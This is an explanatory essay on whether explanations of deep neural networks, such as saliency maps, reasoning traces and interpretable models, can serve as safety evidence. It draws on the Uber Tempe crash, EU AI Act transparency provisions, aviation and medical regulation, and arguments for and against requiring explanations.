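# Explanations as safety evidence for deep neural networks: saliency maps, reasoning traces and the cost of requiring them

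## What an explanation is asked to prove

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules written by an engineer. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs match examples. Companies and governments use such networks to drive cars, read medical scans and recognise objects from the air. Because nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its numbers, regulators, courts and engineers often ask for an explanation of its decisions before they trust it with lives. The field that tries to provide these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Whether an explanation counts as evidence of safety depends first on who wants it and what they mean to do with it.

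Suppose a self-driving car is traveling along a wide city road at night when a woman walks out from the median, away from any crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The network controlling the car either brakes for her or fails to, and someone asks why.

Something very like this happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but never became pedestrian. Each switch discarded the record of her movement, so the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel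 along the next lane. It placed her squarely in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before braking, because Uber had built in a delay to guard against false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber's software could produce such a log because it worked in stages, identifying an object, labelling it, predicting its path and planning a response. An end-to-end network skips these stages and converts camera images directly into steering and braking. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a controller of this type in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. If a similar controller had been driving that night, there would have been no changing label to find.

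### Five people ask why

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) states that a designer of explanations must know who will receive them and what the system will be doing. On the road in Tempe, at least five people have a claim to an explanation.

The developer wants to know what to fix. After the crash, Uber's engineers made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and made it brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A developer can tolerate a mistaken explanation for a while, since rerunning the recorded drive will show whether the fix works. Many people use explanation tools for debugging. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and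 colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Eighteen (52.9%) gave debugging as a goal, and three (8.8%) gave compliance with regulations.

The operator wants to know whether to override now. In Tempe, the operator was a safety driver who was looking down towards her phone. She got no warning when the one-second delay began, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. After the alert, she had too little time to use any explanation. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, doubt that explanations during the drive would be useful to drivers. They are more hopeful about doctors, who may have minutes to consider why a program recommends taking a patient off a ventilator.

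The certifier wants to know whether the car will be safe in cases no one has seen yet. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. For certifiers, the standard requires documents showing how the maker tested the system and, at higher levels, the source code and the origin of the training data. Very little of this material concerns any particular stop the car makes.

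An accident investigator wants the cause of one event, and that cause may lie partly outside the network. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe covers the machine's part in five levels. The first is a device that captures the scene around the robot. The next three add a time-stamped log of sensor readings and movements, a log of high-level decisions, and the reasons for those decisions. The fifth adds tools to view all of these records. The fourth level is hard to meet with an end-to-end network, because someone has to extract the reasons before a device can log them.

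The injured person, or in Tempe her family, wants grounds to contest what happened. The NTSB's findings may not help them, because the agency assigns no fault and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) discusses the "Molly problem", in which a driverless car hits a pedestrian and there are no witnesses, and argues that the resulting questions call for a car that can explain itself. A good recorder would be enough to answer some of them, such as whether the car stopped after the collision and whether it called the emergency services. It is harder to establish why the car failed to brake beforehand, and for that the claimant needs an explanation that will hold up when the manufacturer's experts attack it.

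A system can serve one of these people well and the others not at all. Under the draft standard, a system complies if it reaches the lowest level for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading. The final version, described in IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, keeps a separate scale for each group. A manufacturer that only calls its car "explainable" has not told the certifier which groups the car serves or what level it reaches for each.

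### Why the weights do not answer them

Publishing a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would not help a company explain the network's decisions. The driving controller that Kim and colleagues built, simplified here, illustrates why. Its input is the four latest frames from a dashboard camera, each shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 172,800 numbers. The first layer multiplies small groups of these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The network finally outputs two numbers, an acceleration and a change of course. Training adjusts the weights until these two numbers are close to what human drivers did in recorded drives.

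Such a network has no variable called "pedestrian". Kim and colleagues point out that it contains no labelled states and that whatever it registers about a scene is spread over a great many values. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it extremely challenging to convey the internal state of a model with millions of interdependent features in a form that people can understand.

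The developer has the weights but cannot tell which ones to change, and the operator has no time to look at them. The investigator can rerun the recorded frames and reproduce the failure to brake, which confirms the event but does not explain it. The injured person receives a very large file that they cannot interpret. Only the certifier can make some use of the weights, by running the network on new images, but cannot test every possible image. If each colour value has 256 levels, the number of different frames at that thumbnail size has about 104,000 digits. Nearly all of those frames are noise that no camera will ever record, but the realistic ones are still too many to test. Winfield and colleagues report that one difficulty in drafting the IEEE standard was deciding whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves.

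### Three kinds of explanation

Most of what people offer in place of the weights falls under three headings.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a model after it is built. For images, the procedure usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input said to have mattered to the output. In a photo of a woman with a bicycle, the map would ideally be bright over the woman and bicycle and dark over the sky. Grad-CAM is a well-known method for making these maps. A saliency map is the image form of a feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its share in one output.

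A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model writes before or with its answer. For example, a driving model might write that a pedestrian is crossing and then output a path that slows the car.

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can follow its computation. Examples include short rule lists and scoring systems with a few terms. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ties the degree of interpretability to what a given person can understand from the model alone, so a rule list may be clear to an engineer but not to a juror. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but add that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern networks, including language models.

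### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two separate qualities of a good explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output.

It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator added to a model and trained on explanations that humans wrote. Kim and colleagues had to use this kind of training text. They showed people nearly 7,000 clips of human driving and asked them to say, in the role of a driving instructor, what the driver was doing and why. The resulting sentences ("because the light is red") are an onlooker's guesses about a human driver. A generator trained on them can write "the car is slowing because a pedestrian is crossing" whether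 the controller reacted to the pedestrian or to the brake lights of the car ahead. To address this problem, Kim and colleagues tied the generator's attention to the image regions that the controller used. But the improvement they report is a closer match with the human sentences, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms measures plausibility. They also concede that it is impossible to obtain a true record of the controller's reasons to check the text against.

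The opposite case is a printout of the weights. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) observes that one can always explain a neural network completely by revealing every operation and parameter. For the frame in which the car failed to brake, this would account exactly for the output, but no human could read it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. People's preferences can also favor unfaithful explanations. In the experiments reported in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), readers were more satisfied with explanations whose writers had been prompted to consider a car's purposes than with those whose writers had been discouraged from mentioning them. An explanation such as "It wanted to let her cross"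 can therefore satisfy readers even if it doesn't describe what the network computed.

Faithfulness needs tests on the model instead. If a saliency map marks the woman as the reason for braking, one can blank out her pixels and see whether the car still brakes. If two nearly identical frames produce the same braking, their maps should be nearly identical too. If two networks always brake alike, a faithful method should explain them alike. Each test rests on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. The assumption about the two networks is easy to doubt, since they might brake alike for different reasons. The tests are also much better at refuting faithfulness than at establishing it. Any readable explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will find some input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and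 ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. They apply the same standard to models described as inherently interpretable, because they think that description still needs checking.

Not everyone needs an explanation to be equally faithful to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. A user who trusts the better-looking highlights will make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model did. An operator could accept this, because they only need to know when to step in. An investigator, however, would be left with a false finding about the cause of a death. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worst for a judge who relies on a program's prediction that an offender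 will commit another crime. Even so, 23.5% of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

### One decision and all the others

A certifier wants assurance, which in safety engineering means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case is a document that presents a structured argument, with evidence, for that safety; McDermid and colleagues call it an assurance case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on draft UN rules for automated driving, contrasts this approach with a single pass mark for performance. The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, and the safety case is central to it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing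 fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under a companion proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer's argument must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

"Entire" is limited to what engineers call the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Uber confined its tests around Tempe to roads it had mapped in advance, speeds of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but it did not exclude darkness. A woman crossing outside a crosswalk at night was therefore within the domain, but the NTSB found that the software's design had not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks.

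A log and a faithful explanation can settle whether that car failed to brake at 9:58 p.m. because each change of label erased the pedestrian's track. But the certifier has to sign a broader claim, that on these roads, in these conditions, the car will brake in time for any pedestrian. That claim covers crossings nobody has recorded. Even if the car had made a thousand good stops at crosswalks, each with a faithful explanation, those explanations would not show what it does when someone crosses fifty metres further up the road.

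An explanation of a single event can also explain other failures. In Tempe, investigators found that a rule in the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. The rule applied to any object on any road, so knowing it revealed a whole class of failures. An explanation of one event involving an end-to-end network applies to other scenes only if the network handles them in the same way, which the explanation itself does not establish. Ward draws a similar distinction between projects in *Interpretability requirements*. One team may have to explain accidents after they occur, for legal reasons, while a team that cannot permit any accident may need to predict what its model will do.

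Certifiers still have good reason to care about explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) argues that explanations are needed when a problem is incompletely specified, so that something important is missing from the objective or the tests. Pedestrians away from crosswalks were missing in this way, and an explanation is one way to find such a gap before it causes a crash. By the same reasoning, the paper considers explanations unnecessary for systems validated by long study and real use, among which it includes aircraft collision avoidance.

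McDermid and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which cover the whole model. They consider global explanations the kind suited to a regulator approving a system, but report that most methods available for complex models are local. Their comparison of two networks that predict whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour shows what a global explanation can add. The networks' accuracies were 86.5% and 87.1%, too close to give a regulator a reason to prefer either. Feature attributions then indicated that one network gave real weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on the signs a clinician would check. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the second network is less biased, and claim only that the attributions let a regulator ask better questions. The attributions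 can do this only if they are faithful to both networks.

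## The case for requiring explanations

Advocates of a duty to explain worry that good test scores may hide worse faults than a ventilator network's apparent reliance on age and gender. Their other arguments, which do not depend on test scores, concern operators, investigators, the people a system harms and the law of war.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give acceptable answers in tests by a method nobody knows. It may be reaching those answers for the wrong reasons, and the same method may later produce a disastrous one.

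Suppose a network has to pick out military trucks in aerial photographs, and nearly all the trucks in its training pictures are on dirt tracks. The network could learn to respond to the tracks instead of the trucks. If the test pictures come from the same collection, it will score well, and testing it on ten thousand more of them will raise confidence without exposing the fault. The fault will show when the network labels a school bus on a dirt track as a military truck. A saliency map that was bright over the track and dark over the truck could have warned the testers before that happened, provided the map was faithful.

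Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, make a similar case for engineering. They point out that networks tend to fit common conditions closely and miss rare ones, because rare events barely appear in the training data. They think explanation methods can separate real causes from coincidental patterns and detect the faint signs that come before an extreme event. But they also warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and they want researchers to validate the methods for faithfulness and stability. Their argument therefore supports a duty to supply validated explanations, which is much harder to meet than a duty to supply any explanation.

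### Operators, investigators and claimants

Someone who supervises a machine has to decide when to overrule it, and the output alone gives them little basis for deciding. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers weapons that select and engage targets while a human watches and can intervene. She argues that if the weapon showed what it had concluded at each stage and why, the supervisor could catch an early mistake in its targeting. She adds that designers could in theory let a weapon fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. This safeguard depends on how faithful the explanation is, because a weapon that produced acceptable reasons for whatever it was about to do would always meet the criteria.

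Air traffic controllers are in a similar position. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a small network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone in the middle of a square of airspace. At each step they calculated how sensitive the network's score for its preferred action was to each input, and drew the results as bars. They call this a saliency map, though it is a feature attribution, since no image is involved. The bars for the zone's coordinates were tallest when the aircraft passed close to it, and Mehmeti and colleagues expect displays like this to build controllers' trust. But in the set-up they describe, the zone is always in the same place. The bars for its coordinates therefore measure how the network would respond if the zone moved, which never happened in training, and a controller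 could easily read more into them.

Accidents caused by AI may be harder to investigate than those caused by people. Boothby suggests that others can identify a human's error, understand it and learn from it, whereas with AI it may be impossible to find out in time, or ever, what went wrong. He grants that human decision-makers make mistakes too, and probably more of them as the pace of war increases. A delay in finding the cause matters more when a thousand cars run the same network, because they all share the fault. Human testimony is also imperfect, and aircraft carry recorders partly because a pilot's account of their own mistake can be wrong.

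The argument from contestability has the least to do with average safety. A program that wrongly refuses one applicant in a thousand may be better than any human clerk, but that applicant still needs to know whether it misread their income or counted their postcode against them. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, lists opacity, reliance on correlations, and bias as barriers to understanding automated decisions, and argues that a right to explanation can make such decisions fairer. An applicant needs an explanation of their own case, whereas the testers in the truck example needed only enough faithful maps to notice the dirt tracks. The argument about testing therefore doesn't by itself justify a duty to explain each decision.

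### Weapons and foreseeable effects

The law of armed conflict, as Salmanowitz summarises it, requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. An attacker cannot do any of this without some idea of what the weapon will do. Boothby connects this to Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks. He asks whether an attack can be lawful if nobody can predict its outcome or determine with acceptable reliability that it will be proportionate.

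Salmanowitz argues that explanations would show reviewers where a weapon fails to tell a soldier from a farmer, though they would not improve its accuracy. They would also make it easier to assign responsibility, since someone would have read the explanations and then chosen to delegate the task.

Much of the research on explanation methods goes back to this military problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a multi-year Explainable AI programme and was due to assess its first phase in November 2018. DARPA, as quoted by Salmanowitz, said soldiers would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" intelligent machines. Operators were to test a system in simulation, review its explanations and then decide which future tasks to give it. Like a certifier, they would have to judge unseen cases from explained ones.

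Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants the law to require that autonomous weapons be explicable. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that when nobody can effectively understand how a weapon functions, it becomes hard to predict specific outcomes or hold anyone accountable for them. Civilian law has already responded to similar problems by requiring explicability, both in systems and in the answers owed to people harmed by automated processing. A legal requirement for autonomous weapons would prohibit certain kinds of functioning outright, give national weapon reviews a basis for examining new technology, and help courts judge the use of weapons that remained legal.

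Boothby warns that if an unexplained targeting process is unlawful, the law may prohibit capabilities that already exist or soon will, and that a state fighting for its survival will pursue them anyway. That would make the rule hard to enforce in wartime, but it does not show that the rule is wrong. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set thresholds that depend on the use, with something close to certainty required for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A weapon's test record would then count alongside how well people understand it.

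### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that existing EU law covers and an outside body must assess. Many medical devices that use AI are in this second group.

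The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the maker to give the organisation using the system information about the system as a whole. The maker must also design the system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a natural reading, a maker whose network has no such capabilities can leave that item out, but must still make the output interpretable.

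The instructions have to be "correct", but no clause requires a saliency map supplied with the system to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computed. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, includes explainability techniques among the practices that help a maker comply. A maker could therefore put a plausible but unfaithful map in its compliance file.

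Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who supervise a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. A supervisor might get all the understanding it requires from good training, a reliable confidence score and a stop button. The article sets no test for explanations, though one could argue that nobody can "correctly interpret" an output shown with a misleading one. A technical standard might set such a test. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) describes a forthcoming European standard, EN 18229-1, that will turn Article 14 into engineering methods.

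Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and establishing national authorities. A system that reaches the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

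Of the three provisions, only Article 86 is about individual decisions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system if the resulting decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Commission's first proposal contained no individual rights, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024).

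The right is also narrow, covering only the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions "based mainly upon the output" of a system, so an organisation might try to avoid the duty by showing that its staff did most of the deciding. Article 86 also has no test of faithfulness, so a bank could describe its own procedure accurately and add a plausible story about what the network did. A court might still hold that an invented reason is not "meaningful", and a mathematical argument suggests that common explanation methods may not satisfy Article 86 even when the bank uses them in good faith. *The Right to Explanation* supports such a right but finds Article 86 weak on enforceability and accountability.

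The Omnibus left Article 86 on the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right will probably be of little use before then.

None of the three provisions would apply to a car like the one in Tempe. The Act lists EU vehicle-approval law in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products covered by the laws in that section.

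### Aviation, medicine and defence

The Act's requirements apply to aviation indirectly. The Act amended EU aviation law to require the Commission to take "into account" the section of the Act containing Articles 13 and 14 when it writes rules on AI safety components for aircraft. A technical correction in the Omnibus extends this duty to more articles of the aviation law.

The detailed work falls to EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. In March 2024 it issued the second version of a concept paper on machine learning that assists a human or works in a team with one. According to Mehmeti and colleagues, EASA divides explainability by who needs it: developers, the people using the system in operation, and the organisations that govern and maintain it afterwards. An accident investigator's needs would fall under the third kind. The concept paper covers the first and third kinds under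 AI assurance, and the second under human factors, next to error management. EASA therefore treats explanations for pilots as part of cockpit design, and explanations for engineers as part of the evidence that the system works as intended. The two explainability chapters take up about eight pages each, compared with 38 for learning assurance, which covers how engineers gather the data and train the network.

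EASA cautions that the paper is not "definitive or detailed guidance". Any standard the paper sets for explanations, including how faithful they must be, is a preview of what EASA may later expect from applicants.

EASA is preparing binding rules and opened a consultation on a draft, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Explainability is one element alongside technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports, and the demands vary with a system's authority and its effect on safety. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, quotes one stated aim as AI that is "technically reliable and operationally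 understandable". This seems to mean that a crew should understand the system well enough to work with it, which is much less than having a reason for every output. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. It also drafted a third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until August 12, 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators that September, EASA (2026) still called the third issue "proposed".

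The AI Act covers medical devices more directly. They remain among the products to which Articles 13 and 14 will apply from August 2028, although the European Union has given the Commission a new power to limit those duties where medical-device law already protects people equally well. A hospital that buys a high-risk network for reading scans will then get instructions and a means of oversight, but the patient will have no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the use also appears in Annex III.

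The Pentagon policy that Salmanowitz quoted in 2018 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It demands oversight but doesn't mention explanations or their faithfulness, and Salmanowitz notes that it is hard to tell how much judgment is "appropriate".

### Who would have to keep an unexplained system out of use?

A strict explainability-first requirement allows a system into use only if someone can explain its individual decisions. Of these texts, the weapons proposal from the organisation Article 36 comes closest, but it binds no state. Article 36 also describes explicability as one component of a legal response and leaves room for systems that the requirement would not prohibit.

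The duty in Article 86 concerns individual decisions and arises after the organisation has made one. It does not stop a bank from installing an opaque network, but it may discourage the bank, which would owe an explanation to any rejected applicant who was entitled to one and asked. For lending and hiring, the right could therefore work a little like a condition of use, depending on how much courts expect of a "clear and meaningful" explanation.

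Elsewhere, an opaque network can enter service if its maker documents it properly and people can supervise it. European law therefore does not impose the ban on unexplained networks that a critic might object to. The AI Act also does not give supporters a guarantee of faithful explanations, because Articles 13, 14 and 86 contain no test that an unfaithful one would fail.

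## Three alternatives to explaining opaque models

Critics who distrust explanations disagree about what regulators should ask for instead. Some want to replace opaque models with readable ones. Others would judge an opaque model by its results, much as regulators judge a drug. A more moderate group would keep explanations, but mainly to help engineers find faults.

### Replace the opaque model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making such decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her reasoning goes like this:

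1. A separate explanation cannot match a model everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. The explanation is therefore wrong about some cases, and its reader cannot tell which.
3. An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, so this gap cannot arise.
4. For many high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one.
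5. Where that is so, nobody should use the opaque model.

If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge does not know whether it is wrong about the defendant in court. Even an explanation that always agreed with the model could be wrong about how the model works, because two models can reach the same answers from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race directly.

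Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds only for explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. The finding that Uber's software discarded an object's track whenever its label changed was true, even though it left out almost everything else about the software. Rudin objects that partial explanations often omit what matters. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". At best, such maps show which parts of the picture mattered, but not how the network used them.

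Her best example of a readable alternative is a list of three rules that predicts about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

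*share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules*

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error on the training cases by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take far too long to be practical, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

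COMPAS, by contrast, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%.)

The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin herself notes that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. COMPAS also uses inputs that mean something on their own, such as a person's age, unlike a single pixel from a dashboard camera.

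Rudin considers two possible laws. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Neither would keep an opaque driving network off the road if no interpretable model could match it. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model, but the applications she lists are in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, not driving.

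This position is hardest to apply to tasks for which nobody has a readable substitute. For complex domains, Rudin suggests case-based reasoning, in which a model reaches its answer by comparing a new case with known ones. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations but objects that a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Leonelli would instead divide the task between two models. For a benefits claim, a language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the application. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by stated probabilities, would then check those facts for consistency and work out whether the person was eligible. A rejected applicant could challenge a particular link in the diagram.

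But if the language model misreads the applicant's income, and the wrong figure fits everything else on the form, the readable part will correctly apply its rules to it. Leonelli calls the translation from text to variables the most technically uncertain part of the design. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Engineers can write readable rules for braking, but a neural network still has to find the pedestrian in the image.

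### Test it like a drug

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, thinks a similar standard should apply to opaque models:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Trials justify this because they measure the effect directly.
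3. Medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so a convincing account of why something should work may be wrong.
4. Researchers can test an opaque model's accuracy, just as they test a drug's effect.
5. When a model passes, doctors can rely on it without an explanation.

London accepts that the most powerful techniques often gain accuracy by giving up access to what the machine has learned. He also quotes a demanding standard for explanation from research on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from specialists and were built before neural networks became dominant. By that standard, a system justifies its advice by showing that the advice is reasonable given the causes at work and the principles of the domain. A saliency map does not show this, and even a perfectly readable model cannot if doctors themselves do not know the causes.

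London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. If he is right, rejecting an accurate model because nobody can explain it may leave patients with a less accurate doctor. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar view in 2021, calling explanations of individual medical decisions a false hope and arguing for rigorous validation instead.

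The comparison with drugs is weakest when the test differs from real use in a way nobody has noticed. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's illness. A network like that can score well in one hospital and much worse in another with different equipment, a difference that would not affect how well aspirin works.

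Defenders of testing can reply that drug trials have blind spots too, and that the remedy is to test in more hospitals and monitor the model after release. But testers have to guess which differences between hospitals might matter, and knowing what the network relies on would help them. Rudin is critical of post-hoc explanations, but thinks that even one of those would have exposed the "portable" problem.

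London's argument is also easier to accept when a doctor makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A driverless car has nobody in the doctor's role to review its decisions. A successful trial of a lending model also doesn't give a rejected loan applicant grounds to contest the decision.

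### Keep explanations for the engineers

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, does not want armies to abandon explanations, but thinks they are useful to fewer people than their advocates suppose. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI at all, or only simple AI that engineers can already follow. For the opaque ones, his argument is this:

1. Soldiers need to predict when a weapon will fail, which they can often do without knowing why.
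2. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the factors behind a decision, and a full one will take too long to read.
3. Soldiers learn to predict a particular system by training with it.
4. Engineers have the time and knowledge to use explanations when they design a system or trace a fault.
5. Explanations therefore belong mainly in design and repair, and having them does not make a weapon fit to use.

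Wood's best example is a combat assault dog. Its handler cannot inspect the dog's reasons but knows from long training when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but be worse at predicting this one. Wood says he can recognise at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and he doubts that a written guide to them would help a stranger much.

Salmanowitz hoped that a supervisor who could read explanations of a weapon's decisions would catch its mistakes early. Wood answers that nobody would read the explanations of an unsupervised weapon, and that a supervisor in combat may not have time to. He also fears that commanders will treat explanations as a "check box" and hand a system to people who have barely trained with it. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and killed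 the 290 people aboard. Wood blames failures of teamwork between the crew, their combat system and other units, rather than a lack of explainability.

The comparison with dogs is imperfect, however. A handler works with the same dog for years and can rely on its habits, but a software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight, so experience with the old version may mislead the handler.

Vinuesa and colleagues want certifiers to use explanations as well. They compare explaining a model to inspecting a structure, since both look for the reasons behind good performance instead of only measuring it. Under their certification scheme, engineers would check explanations against known physics, watch how the explanations change under unfamiliar or extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model's predictions are uncertain. For example, if the feature attributions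 for a network that predicts the load on an aircraft's wing gave airspeed almost no weight, an engineer would have reason to doubt the network even after a perfect test score. Vinuesa and colleagues grant that a perfect model would not need this inspection, but they consider such a model utopian.

Explanations must meet a higher standard in certification than in debugging. A developer who follows a wrong explanation finds out when the fix fails, but a certifier who accepts it as evidence may let an unsafe aircraft into service.

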